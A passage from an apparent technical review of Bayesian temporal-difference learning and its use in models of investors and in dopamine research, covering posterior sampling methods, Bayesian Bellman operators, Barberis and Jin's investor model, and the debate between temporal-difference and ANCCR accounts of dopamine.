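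With artificial noise, a miss of 1 is unlikely but not impossible, and its likelihood is the same whether the candidate assigns Stay a value of 0 or a million. The likelihood summed over all such candidates is therefore infinite, so only the prior limits their share of the posterior. With ε = 2 and a prior standard deviation of 10, they make up about 79 per cent of the posterior, even though the agent has tried both actions. With ε = 0.25, they make up less than 1 per cent. A wider prior, which researchers sometimes use to encourage exploration, increases their share.

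Ho and colleagues prove that the likelihood has this flat direction whenever some policy can avoid the goal forever. Discounting helps, because a candidate that prefers Stay then predicts a utility of (1−β)Q(Stay), which depends on the value of Stay. But it also changes the problem and possibly the best policy. A prior could exclude policies that avoid the goal forever, but nobody has found a general way to construct such a prior.

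### Results in Deep Sea

Guo and colleagues tested their method in a version of Deep Sea that also gives a small reward for each move left. They compared it with bootstrapped DQN and with Strens's posterior sampling over complete models. On a ten-by-ten grid, averaged over three runs, the new method stopped losing reward relative to the best policy after about 200 episodes. Its total loss was much lower than either alternative's, and bootstrapped DQN's loss was still rising.

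They also measured how long each method took to bring its average loss per episode down to 0.5, using five runs for each grid size. For a grid of depth d, the time grew roughly as d^3.4 with the new method and d^6.8 with model sampling, so doubling the depth multiplied it by about 11 and 110 respectively. But the new method assumes that trying an action once reveals its successor probabilities, which suits a grid where moves are deterministic. The model-sampling agent had to learn those probabilities, although they helped it by counting every observation ten times.

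Ho and colleagues isolated the effect of the likelihood in a smaller experiment on a grid of depth 5. They compared their posterior, which uses a Bellman-equation likelihood, with three that used temporal-difference targets containing estimates from the previous episode. They calculated each policy's probability without Monte Carlo sampling in all four cases, so differences in sampling quality could not explain the results. Over ten runs, the Bellman-equation version lost less reward than the temporal-difference versions when ε, the amount of artificial noise, was 0.01 or 0.1. One temporal-difference version did better at ε = 0.02, and all the methods failed when ε was 0.5 or more. The advantage therefore depends on ε, and this grid is too small to show how the methods compare on large problems.

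### The cost of the exact equations

Small values of ε make the posterior accurate but hard to sample. When Ho and colleagues replaced the exact calculation with 2,000 steps of a standard Monte Carlo sampler per episode, the sampler did not reliably find the best policy at ε = 0.01 and was slow to find it at 0.1. The exact calculation is impractical for larger problems because it considers every combination of best actions in the successor states. Two actions in each of 20 states give more than a million combinations.

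Guo and colleagues use a more elaborate sampler with 20 to 100 candidate tables. It gives new data a large ε at first, reduces it gradually, and raises it again if the candidates stop moving freely. Each update goes through all the data collected so far, so the total computation grows with the square of the amount of data.

Averaging over successors is another obstacle. In a small problem, the agent can estimate the transition probabilities along with the action values, but its method is no longer model-free. With a simulator, it can draw several successors each time it evaluates the likelihood. An agent with neither a model nor a simulator can use the one successor it observed, but this brings back the noise from random transitions and the bias that pulls the values of Good and Bad together.

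### Bayesian Bellman operators

*Bayesian Bellman Operators* (Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson, 2021) still uses the sampled target, but its posterior instead describes the Bellman operator, the rule that turns a set of estimates into the average target for each action. The agent holds its current estimates fixed and learns a distribution over these average targets.

For example, if the agent values Good at 4 and Bad at 0, its targets for Invest are 4.6 and 1, and with enough data its posterior narrows around their average, 2.8. This belief is correct about the average target under the current estimates, but it would be wrong about the value of Invest, which is 5.5. When the estimate for Good rises to 10, the agent recalculates the targets as 10 and 1, and the posterior for the new average narrows around 5.5. The agent looks for estimates that equal the average of their own targets.

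The posterior accounts for the changing target because it depends explicitly on the estimates used to calculate that target. Fellows and colleagues prove that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the true average targets or on the closest function that the model can represent. With a normal likelihood, any solution is then a temporal-difference fixed point. This result does not require the targets to be normally distributed, but a poor choice of σ can still make the agent too certain or too uncertain while data are accumulating.

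The posterior for a single set of estimates still treats the successor values as known. The practical algorithm therefore trains several sets, each with its own targets and a different random prior, to spread uncertainty backwards as bootstrapped DQN does. The method also avoids the double-sampling problem, because the agent can draw two functions from its posterior instead of two successors.

The theory also gives a Bayesian reason for target networks. One set of weights quickly learns the average target, while a second set, which supplies the values of next states, slowly follows the first. If the posterior described Q directly, as earlier methods assumed, the two sets would be identical and the slower one would have no purpose.

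Fellows and colleagues tested the algorithm on two control tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and swinging up a pole. Each task gave a reward only for reaching the goal region and penalized every action, so an agent that never found the reward would learn to do nothing. Their method succeeded in all five runs of each task. Soft actor–critic, a widely used method that explores by keeping its actions random, failed consistently, and a version adapted to these tasks reached the goal in one run out of five. A Bayesian version without the second set of weights failed both tasks. This suggests that the change in what the posterior describes matters in practice, although two tasks with five runs each are a small test.

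## Experienced utility in models and studies of people and animals

Economists and neuroscientists judge a temporal-difference model of people or animals by whether it matches behaviour, so a rule that learns badly can still be a good description.

### Ilut and Valchev's model

Ilut and Valchev model a person who faces a Markov decision process and is unsure of Q*. The person starts with a Gaussian-process belief about the whole function. Each period, the person learns from last period's utility, decides how hard to think, and then acts.

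Learning from utility costs no effort. The person observes last period's utility u and the new state s', and treats the utility as a signal with the structure

u = Q*(s,a) − β Q*(s',a')

where a' is the action that the person's estimates rank highest in s'. The person then updates the estimate for every state x and action b, as in the Gaussian-process methods but without measurement noise. Each estimate changes by a gain times the temporal-difference error, u + βQ̂(s',a') − Q̂(s,a), where Q̂ is the estimate before the update. The gain is the covariance between Q*(x,b) and the signal, divided by the variance of the signal.

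Thinking is a second source of information. It might be value iteration or working through a decision tree, but Ilut and Valchev model only the result, a set of noisy signals about the action values in the current state. More thinking makes the signals more precise. Its cost depends on how much it reduces uncertainty. For a single action value, halving the variance always costs (κ/2) ln 2, where κ measures how costly thinking is.

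The person chooses how to think and act together, by maximising

Σ π(a) Q̂(s,a) − d Σ σ²(a) − cost of thinking

Here Q̂ includes the results of thinking, σ²(a) is the remaining variance of the belief about action a, and d measures how much the person dislikes being unsure. The choice probabilities π(a) must also have an entropy of at least h Σ σ²(a), where h measures the desire to experiment. Entropy is zero for a choice made with certainty and ln 2, about 0.69, for a coin toss.

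The solution is softmax choice, with a temperature τ that depends on the remaining uncertainty. Suppose a person in Start estimates Invest at 5.5 and Cash at 5, and h is 0.1. If the two variances add up to 6.6, the temperature is 1 and the person invests 62 per cent of the time. If they add up to 1.4, the temperature is about 0.15 and the person invests 97 per cent of the time. A total of 8 would require an entropy of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, which is more than a choice between two options can have, so the person has to think before acting.

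The person thinks only about quantities whose variance exceeds a common threshold, proportional to κ/(d + τh), and reduces each variance to that threshold. For example, if the threshold is 1 and the person has independent beliefs about two actions, with variances of 4 and 0.25, the person thinks about the first action until the variance is 1 and ignores the second.

This rule can lead a person to think about something that doesn't help them choose. Suppose their beliefs about the values of Invest and Cash each have a variance of 4, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The person is then much less sure of the overall level of the two values than of the difference between them. With a threshold of 1, they think only about the level. This reduces the total variance from 8 to 1.4, so they now take the higher-ranked action 97 per cent of the time. But the probability that Cash is the better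 action stays at 29 per cent, because they have learned nothing about the difference.

If thinking takes no effort, the person learns Q* and behaves like the agents in standard economic models. If h is zero, the person never experiments. Between these extremes, a single set of covariances determines how much weight the person gives to experience and to reasoning, whereas earlier models usually kept separate estimates and combined them using an assumed rule. Ilut and Valchev propose applying the model to consumption and saving, but their 2024 paper does not test it against data.

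### Treating a random outcome as exact

The signal uses the value of one successor state instead of the average over successors, and it is treated as noise-free. Suppose the person already knows that Good is worth 10 and Bad is worth 0. After an investment that leads to Good, the signal implies that Invest is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Because the gain is 1, the person becomes certain of this value. After an investment that leads to Bad, the person becomes certain that Invest is worth 1, although its true value, averaged over both outcomes, is 5.5.

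If the next investment turns out differently, the person observes something they had ruled out. The signal's variance is now zero, so the formula for the gain divides zero by zero.

Uncertainty about the successors only delays the problem. A person who has reached Good once and Bad once has two exact equations, Q(Start, Invest) − 0.9 V(Good) = 1 and Q(Start, Invest) − 0.9 V(Bad) = 1. These imply that Good and Bad have the same value. When the person sells in Good for 10, the estimate for Bad also becomes 10, but the person then gets a utility of 0 in Bad, which contradicts that estimate.

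Ilut and Valchev state without proof that the approximation is asymptotically consistent, meaning that the estimates converge to Q* if the person visits every state with positive probability. Q-learning converges under Watkins and Dayan's conditions, but one of these is that the step sizes, or gains, for each action add up to infinity. In the example, the first gain is 1 and the next is undefined. If the person ignored later outcomes, the estimate would stay at 10 or 1 forever.

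Ilut and Valchev mention in a footnote that adding noise could relax an approximation in this part of the model. They may be referring to using the highest-ranked action in place of the optimal policy, but noise would also help when the next state is random. If the person knows the values of Good and Bad, starts with a vague belief about Invest and treats the signal from investing as having a noise variance of 20.25, the estimate is the average of the 10s and 1s, which converges to 5.5.

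The amount of noise has to depend on the action. If every signal were equally noisy, a person who also has to learn the successor values would end up with the biased values of 7.8 for Good and 2.2 for Bad. Treating the payoffs in Good and Bad as exact removes the bias in this example, but in general the right amount of noise depends on how much the successor values differ, which the person is still learning.

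### Experience for someone who knows the rules

Ilut and Valchev assume that the person already knows the utility function and the transition probabilities, so receiving 1 for investing gives the person no new information. Before investing, the person could write down the exact identity for every state and action, and these equations have a single solution, Q*. A person with unlimited ability to reason would know Q* before making any choice, and no experience could change it.

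The uncertainty in the model is therefore about consequences the person has not worked out. A chess player who knows all the rules can be unsure in the same way about who is winning. Ilut and Valchev compare their reasoning signals to what economists call fact-free learning, in which people discover something new without receiving new facts.

Experience could still help such a person by drawing attention to one equation among many. Someone who has just invested might easily compare the value of investing with the values of what can follow. This would justify assuming that an update based on the average over Good and Bad takes no effort.

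If a person knows that investing leads to Good or Bad with equal probability, reaching Good reveals nothing about the value of investing, so it doesn't justify an update. Ilut and Valchev base the update on the one state that followed, partly because averaging over all possible next states is difficult. But even a person who can't calculate the average could recognise that the outcome was partly luck and give it less weight.

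If the person did not know the rules, utilities and next states would be real evidence about the world. The reasoning signals would then be hard to explain, because they are centred on the true Q*, and nobody can work out the true value of investing by reasoning alone without knowing the chance of success.

Overreaction to luck may be an advantage in a model of people. Ilut and Valchev hope to explain why past income shocks affect later consumption. Someone who knew the odds and reasoned perfectly would respond to a past shock only through its effect on their current state, such as their wealth. If a person raises their estimate of an action's value after a lucky outcome, the shock would also affect their later choices through that estimate. The size of this additional effect would be determined by the noise in the signal, which researchers could estimate from behaviour.

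### Investors who learn from their own returns

Barberis and Jin (2023), in *Model-free and Model-based Learning as Joint Drivers of Investor Behavior*, apply Q-learning to investors who decide each year what fraction of their wealth to hold in stocks. The investors choose among 11 allocations, from 0 to 100 per cent, and keep the rest in an asset with no return. The flow utility is the logarithm of one plus the portfolio's return. The model leaves out the state, so the investor has one estimate for each allocation.

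In their worked example, the discount factor is 0.97, the step size is 0.5 and all the estimates start at zero. The first five years produce these updates:

| Year | Share in stocks | Market return | Temporal-difference error | New estimate for that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | −17.4% | −0.130 | −0.065 |
| 2 | 30% | 18.3% | 0.053 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 100% | −1.3% | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 30% | 12.8% | 0.037 | 0.045 |
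| 5 | 40% | −16.6% | −0.035 | −0.007 |

In the third year, the investor loses money but raises the estimate for holding only stocks. The target includes 0.97 times the highest current estimate, which is 0.026, and this outweighs the loss of 0.013. The investor also makes smaller changes to the estimates for similar proportions of stocks. After the loss in the first year, the estimates for 60 and 80 per cent each fell by 0.015.

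Learning the best share to hold in stocks this way would take far longer than a lifetime. With the return distribution that Barberis and Jin assume, the best share is about three-quarters, and it adds only about 0.011 a year to expected utility compared with holding no stocks. The yearly utility from this share has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so estimates after 30 years mostly reflect luck. An investor would have to hold this share for nearly 180 years before the standard error of the average utility fell to 0.011.

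The investors also have a model-based system, which keeps a probability distribution of market returns. With a step size of 0.5, it gives the latest return a probability of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and so on. The system uses this distribution to calculate the value of every share. The investors average the model-free and model-based values and choose using a softmax.

Both systems lead investors to hold more stocks after the market rises. The model-based system raises its estimate of future returns. The model-free system makes investors more likely to choose the share they just held, especially if it was large, because large shares earn more. In one simulation of the model-free system, a market return of 20 per cent raised the expected next share from 71 to 75 per cent for an investor who held 80 per cent in stocks, but lowered it from 33 to 32 per cent for an investor who held 20 per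 cent.

Past returns influence the model-free system for longer than the model-based system. In a revision of the paper, Barberis and Jin (2026) simulated 300,000 investors for each of 150 combinations of settings. On average, the influence of a past return halved in less than a year for the model-based choice and in about ten years for the model-free choice. The model-free system mainly updates its estimate for the share that the investor has just held, so its other estimates still reflect older returns.

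This difference could explain why investors' expectations in surveys depend mostly on the last year or two of returns, while the amount they hold in stocks also depends on much older returns. Barberis and Jin suggest that people use both systems when they invest, but only the model-based system when they answer questions about future returns, because the model-free system involves no beliefs about returns. Barberis and Jin simulated another 600 combinations of settings. In all 480 that gave the model-free system some weight, investors' holdings depended more on distant returns than their expectations did.

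The same mechanism weakens the link between expectations and holdings. A study of Vanguard investors by Giglio and colleagues (2021) found that those who expected returns one percentage point higher held only about one percentage point more in stocks, much less than standard theory predicts. Barberis and Jin's model produces a similar figure when the systems have equal weight. However, part of the effect arises because the model doesn't let investors borrow to buy stocks or bet against them. Even purely model-based investors respond relatively little to their expectations, because many would like to hold more than 100 per cent or less than zero in stocks but can't.

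Investors' holdings also depend more on returns they have experienced as investors than on earlier returns. The model reproduces this pattern in almost all simulations with equal weights and in none with only model-based learning. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Barberis and Jin assume that model-free learning starts when a person begins to invest. They support the assumption with a brain-imaging study by Dunne and colleagues (2016), in which participants played slot machines and watched others play. Activity in the ventral striatum matched a model-free error only when the participants played themselves.

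The model also produces inertia. About 40 per cent of purely model-free investors keep the same share of their money in stocks from one year to the next, compared with slightly more than 10 per cent of purely model-based ones. Transaction costs and inattention could also cause inertia. Model-free investors with identical goals end up with very different holdings, because each happens to do well with a different share early on. The 2023 version of the paper also said the model helps explain why many households own no stocks, but the 2026 abstract no longer mentions this.

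### The two-step task

The assumption that people combine model-free and model-based learning comes from laboratory experiments. The best known is the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. A participant first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to state X 70 per cent of the time and to state Y otherwise, while B has the opposite probabilities. The participant then makes a second choice and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the participant always has more to learn.

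The most informative trials are those in which a win follows an unusual transition. Suppose A leads to Y and the participant wins there. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A came before the win. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to Y. (With one-step updates, the win would affect the estimate for A only after A had led to Y again, so researchers often give the model-free learner an eligibility trace.)

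Daw and colleagues found both patterns in people's choices. Activity in the ventral striatum also reflected both kinds of value, although a purely model-free error should not depend on the participant's knowledge of the transitions.

An experiment by Charness and Levin (2005) creates a similar conflict. A reward for choosing Left also signals that Right will be better next time. Barberis and Jin report that participants nevertheless stayed with Left in nearly half of all decisions.

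Such evidence is indirect, because a person who plans with a mistaken model can look like a model-free learner. For example, a participant in the two-step task who thought that A had become more likely to lead to Y would also choose A again after winning at Y. Barberis and Jin acknowledge that Feher da Silva and colleagues (2023) dispute part of the evidence, but object that these critics offer no concrete alternative. The lack of an alternative is a reason to keep using the framework, but it does not answer the criticism.

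### Dopamine and the temporal-difference error

The main biological evidence for temporal-difference learning involves dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to signal to others. Barberis and Jin credit two papers with linking the two, by Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) and by Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997). The second compared δ with the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice after a cue such as a light or a sound. At first, the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the cue instead and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice did not come, they fired less than normal at the time it was due.

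Suppose a tone sounds at an unpredictable moment and juice worth 10 follows one period later. Before learning, δ is 0 at the tone and 10 at the juice. Once the animal has learned that the state after the tone is worth 10, δ is about 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the tone and 10 − 10 = 0 at the juice. If the juice does not come, δ is −10.

The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* describes an October 2025 preprint in which Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard looked for the circuit that performs this subtraction. In mice, the team traced it to only two types of neuron: dopamine neurons in the midbrain and neurons in the striatum that send signals to them.

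A signal that looks like δ may not affect learning as δ does. If dopamine carries the error in a model-free algorithm, artificially activating dopamine neurons after a cue should raise the cue's value. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments that tested this in rats. The rats learned which events followed the cues, whether or not those events were rewarding, but the cues did not gain value. Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017), in *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, review evidence that prediction errors support much more than the transfer of value from a reward to a cue.

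### Learning backwards from rewards

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals look back from a reward to find its cause. Their model is called ANCCR, for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". It first estimates how often a cue comes before a reward, then uses Bayes' rule to work out how often a reward follows the cue:

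P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward)/P(cue)

For example, suppose an animal has encountered 80 cues and 50 rewards, and a cue came before 40 of the rewards. The backward probability, that a cue came before a given reward, is 40/50, or 0.8. Multiplying it by the ratio of rewards to cues, 50/80, gives the forward probability that a reward follows a given cue, which is 0.5. In this model, dopamine indicates that an event is important enough for the animal to look for its cause.

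Jeong and colleagues designed 11 tests for which the two theories make different predictions, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. In the first, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. Under the temporal-difference theory, the dopamine response to each drop should fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that setting, but it rose in every animal. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so Jeong and colleagues reject the explanation that the response rose because the mice were gradually discovering that they liked sugar.

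In another test, the delay between a tone and the sugar increased permanently from 3 to 9 seconds. The dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly, although discounting should have reduced it. When the sugar stopped, the mice stopped licking after the tone well before their dopamine response to it disappeared.

In one test, the prediction of temporal-difference learning depended heavily on which periods the model treated as states. Jeong and colleagues kept giving sugar after every tone but added unannounced sugar between trials, and the dopamine response to the tone fell. A model that represents only the time between tone and sugar predicts no change. But if the time between trials is also a state with a value, the extra sugar can raise that value and reduce the prediction error when the tone sounds.

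### The dispute since 2025

Qian, Burrell and colleagues explored this possibility with mice that learned to associate an odour, A, with water, in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). Odour A came on 40 per cent of trials, and water followed it 75 per cent of the time. Another 20 per cent of trials had an odour that was never followed by water, and the remaining 40 per cent were blank. In the next phase, one group also received water on 75 per cent of the blank trials, without warning. A second group received the same extra water, but a new odour, C, preceded it.

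In both groups, the probability of water without odour A rose from 0 to 0.5. The difference between the probabilities of water with and without odour A, a simple measure of how informative the odour is, therefore fell from 0.75 to 0.25. But only the mice that received unannounced water began to lick less after odour A. Their dopamine response to it also fell substantially, and much more than the other group's.

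Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference if the mice assign a value to waiting between trials. When odour A arrives, the error is the discounted value of the state after the odour minus the value of waiting. If these are 7 and 1, the error is 6. If unannounced water raises the value of waiting to 4, the error falls to 3, even though water follows odour A as often as before. When odour C announces the extra water, a mouse that smells nothing can infer that no water is about to arrive, so waiting gains less value.

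This explanation depends on how the mice represent time between trials. Qian and colleagues found that a model with no states for that period predicted no change in either group, while one that tracked elapsed time perfectly predicted a fall in both. A model with a more suitable set of states fitted the results, and neural networks trained with temporal differences developed similar states. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes (2025)*, a commentary on the study, concludes that the results reaffirm the temporal-difference account. But a theory is harder to refute if its states can be changed to fit different results. The networks are therefore important evidence for the account, because the researchers did not choose their states by hand.

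*Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* provides further evidence that states can be beliefs. Mice chose between two options whose chances of reward changed without warning. They tended to ignore a single failure after a correct choice but switched after several in a row. Standard reinforcement learning accounted for their dopamine release less accurately than models in which the mice infer which option is currently better.

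Supporters of the backward-looking theory explain the results with odour C differently. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* suggests that mice treat odours that come before the same reward as partly interchangeable. Extra water with no odour before it weakens the association between odour A and the reward. When odour C comes before the extra water, every reward still follows some odour, which protects the association.

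Both explanations are incomplete without an account of how learning affects behaviour. Extra water between trials does not make the state after odour A less valuable, yet the mice lick less when they smell that odour. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* finds that licking in this kind of experiment follows the dopamine response and not the learned value. If so, licking is an unreliable measure of how valuable an animal thinks a state is.

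Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, raised a new challenge from the laboratory that developed ANCCR. Mice heard a short tone before each drop of sugar water. They took an average of 94 trials to begin licking in response to the tone when trials were 60 seconds apart, and 8.8 when trials were 600 seconds apart. Both groups therefore needed about an hour and a half of training, although the first received about ten times as many rewards. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

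The pattern held for intervals from 30 to 600 seconds. It weakened at one-hour intervals, where mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3. Giving mice only six trials a day at 60-second intervals did not speed up their learning, so fewer trials per day do not explain the result.

The time between rewards mattered more than the time between tones. When the tones stayed a minute apart but sugar followed only half of them, the mice learned after 45 rewards, about half the usual number. This also conflicts with some theories based on information and timing, which predict no change in the number of rewards needed. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues had defended a theory of this general kind, in which learning depends on how much a cue reveals about when a reward will arrive (*Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, 2024).

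ANCCR predicts the proportional pattern because it updates the backward probability only when a reward arrives. It must therefore learn more from each reward when rewards are rarer, so that this probability has the same memory span as the model's running estimate of how common cues and rewards are. A standard temporal-difference model fitted much worse, scoring 445.5 to ANCCR's 347.2 on a measure where lower is better. When Burke and colleagues made its step size proportional to the time between rewards, its score fell to 352.7. Most of the difference therefore comes from the step size, which the temporal-difference identity does not determine.

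A Kalman filter gives one reason for an animal to take larger steps when rewards are further apart, because values have more time to drift between them. But this effect is too small, since a long-run gain of 0.1 with short intervals rises only to about 0.28 when the intervals are ten times longer.

Burke and colleagues also measured dopamine when an expected reward did not arrive. In a standard temporal-difference model, once a tone has gained value, a missing reward should produce a negative error. In mice that received sugar after half the tones, the response to the tone appeared after an average of 25 unrewarded trials, but dopamine did not begin to dip at the missing reward until after 107. Burke and colleagues acknowledge that a temporal-difference model could allow for this delay if animals first learned that the tone predicts sugar and only later learned when to expect it.
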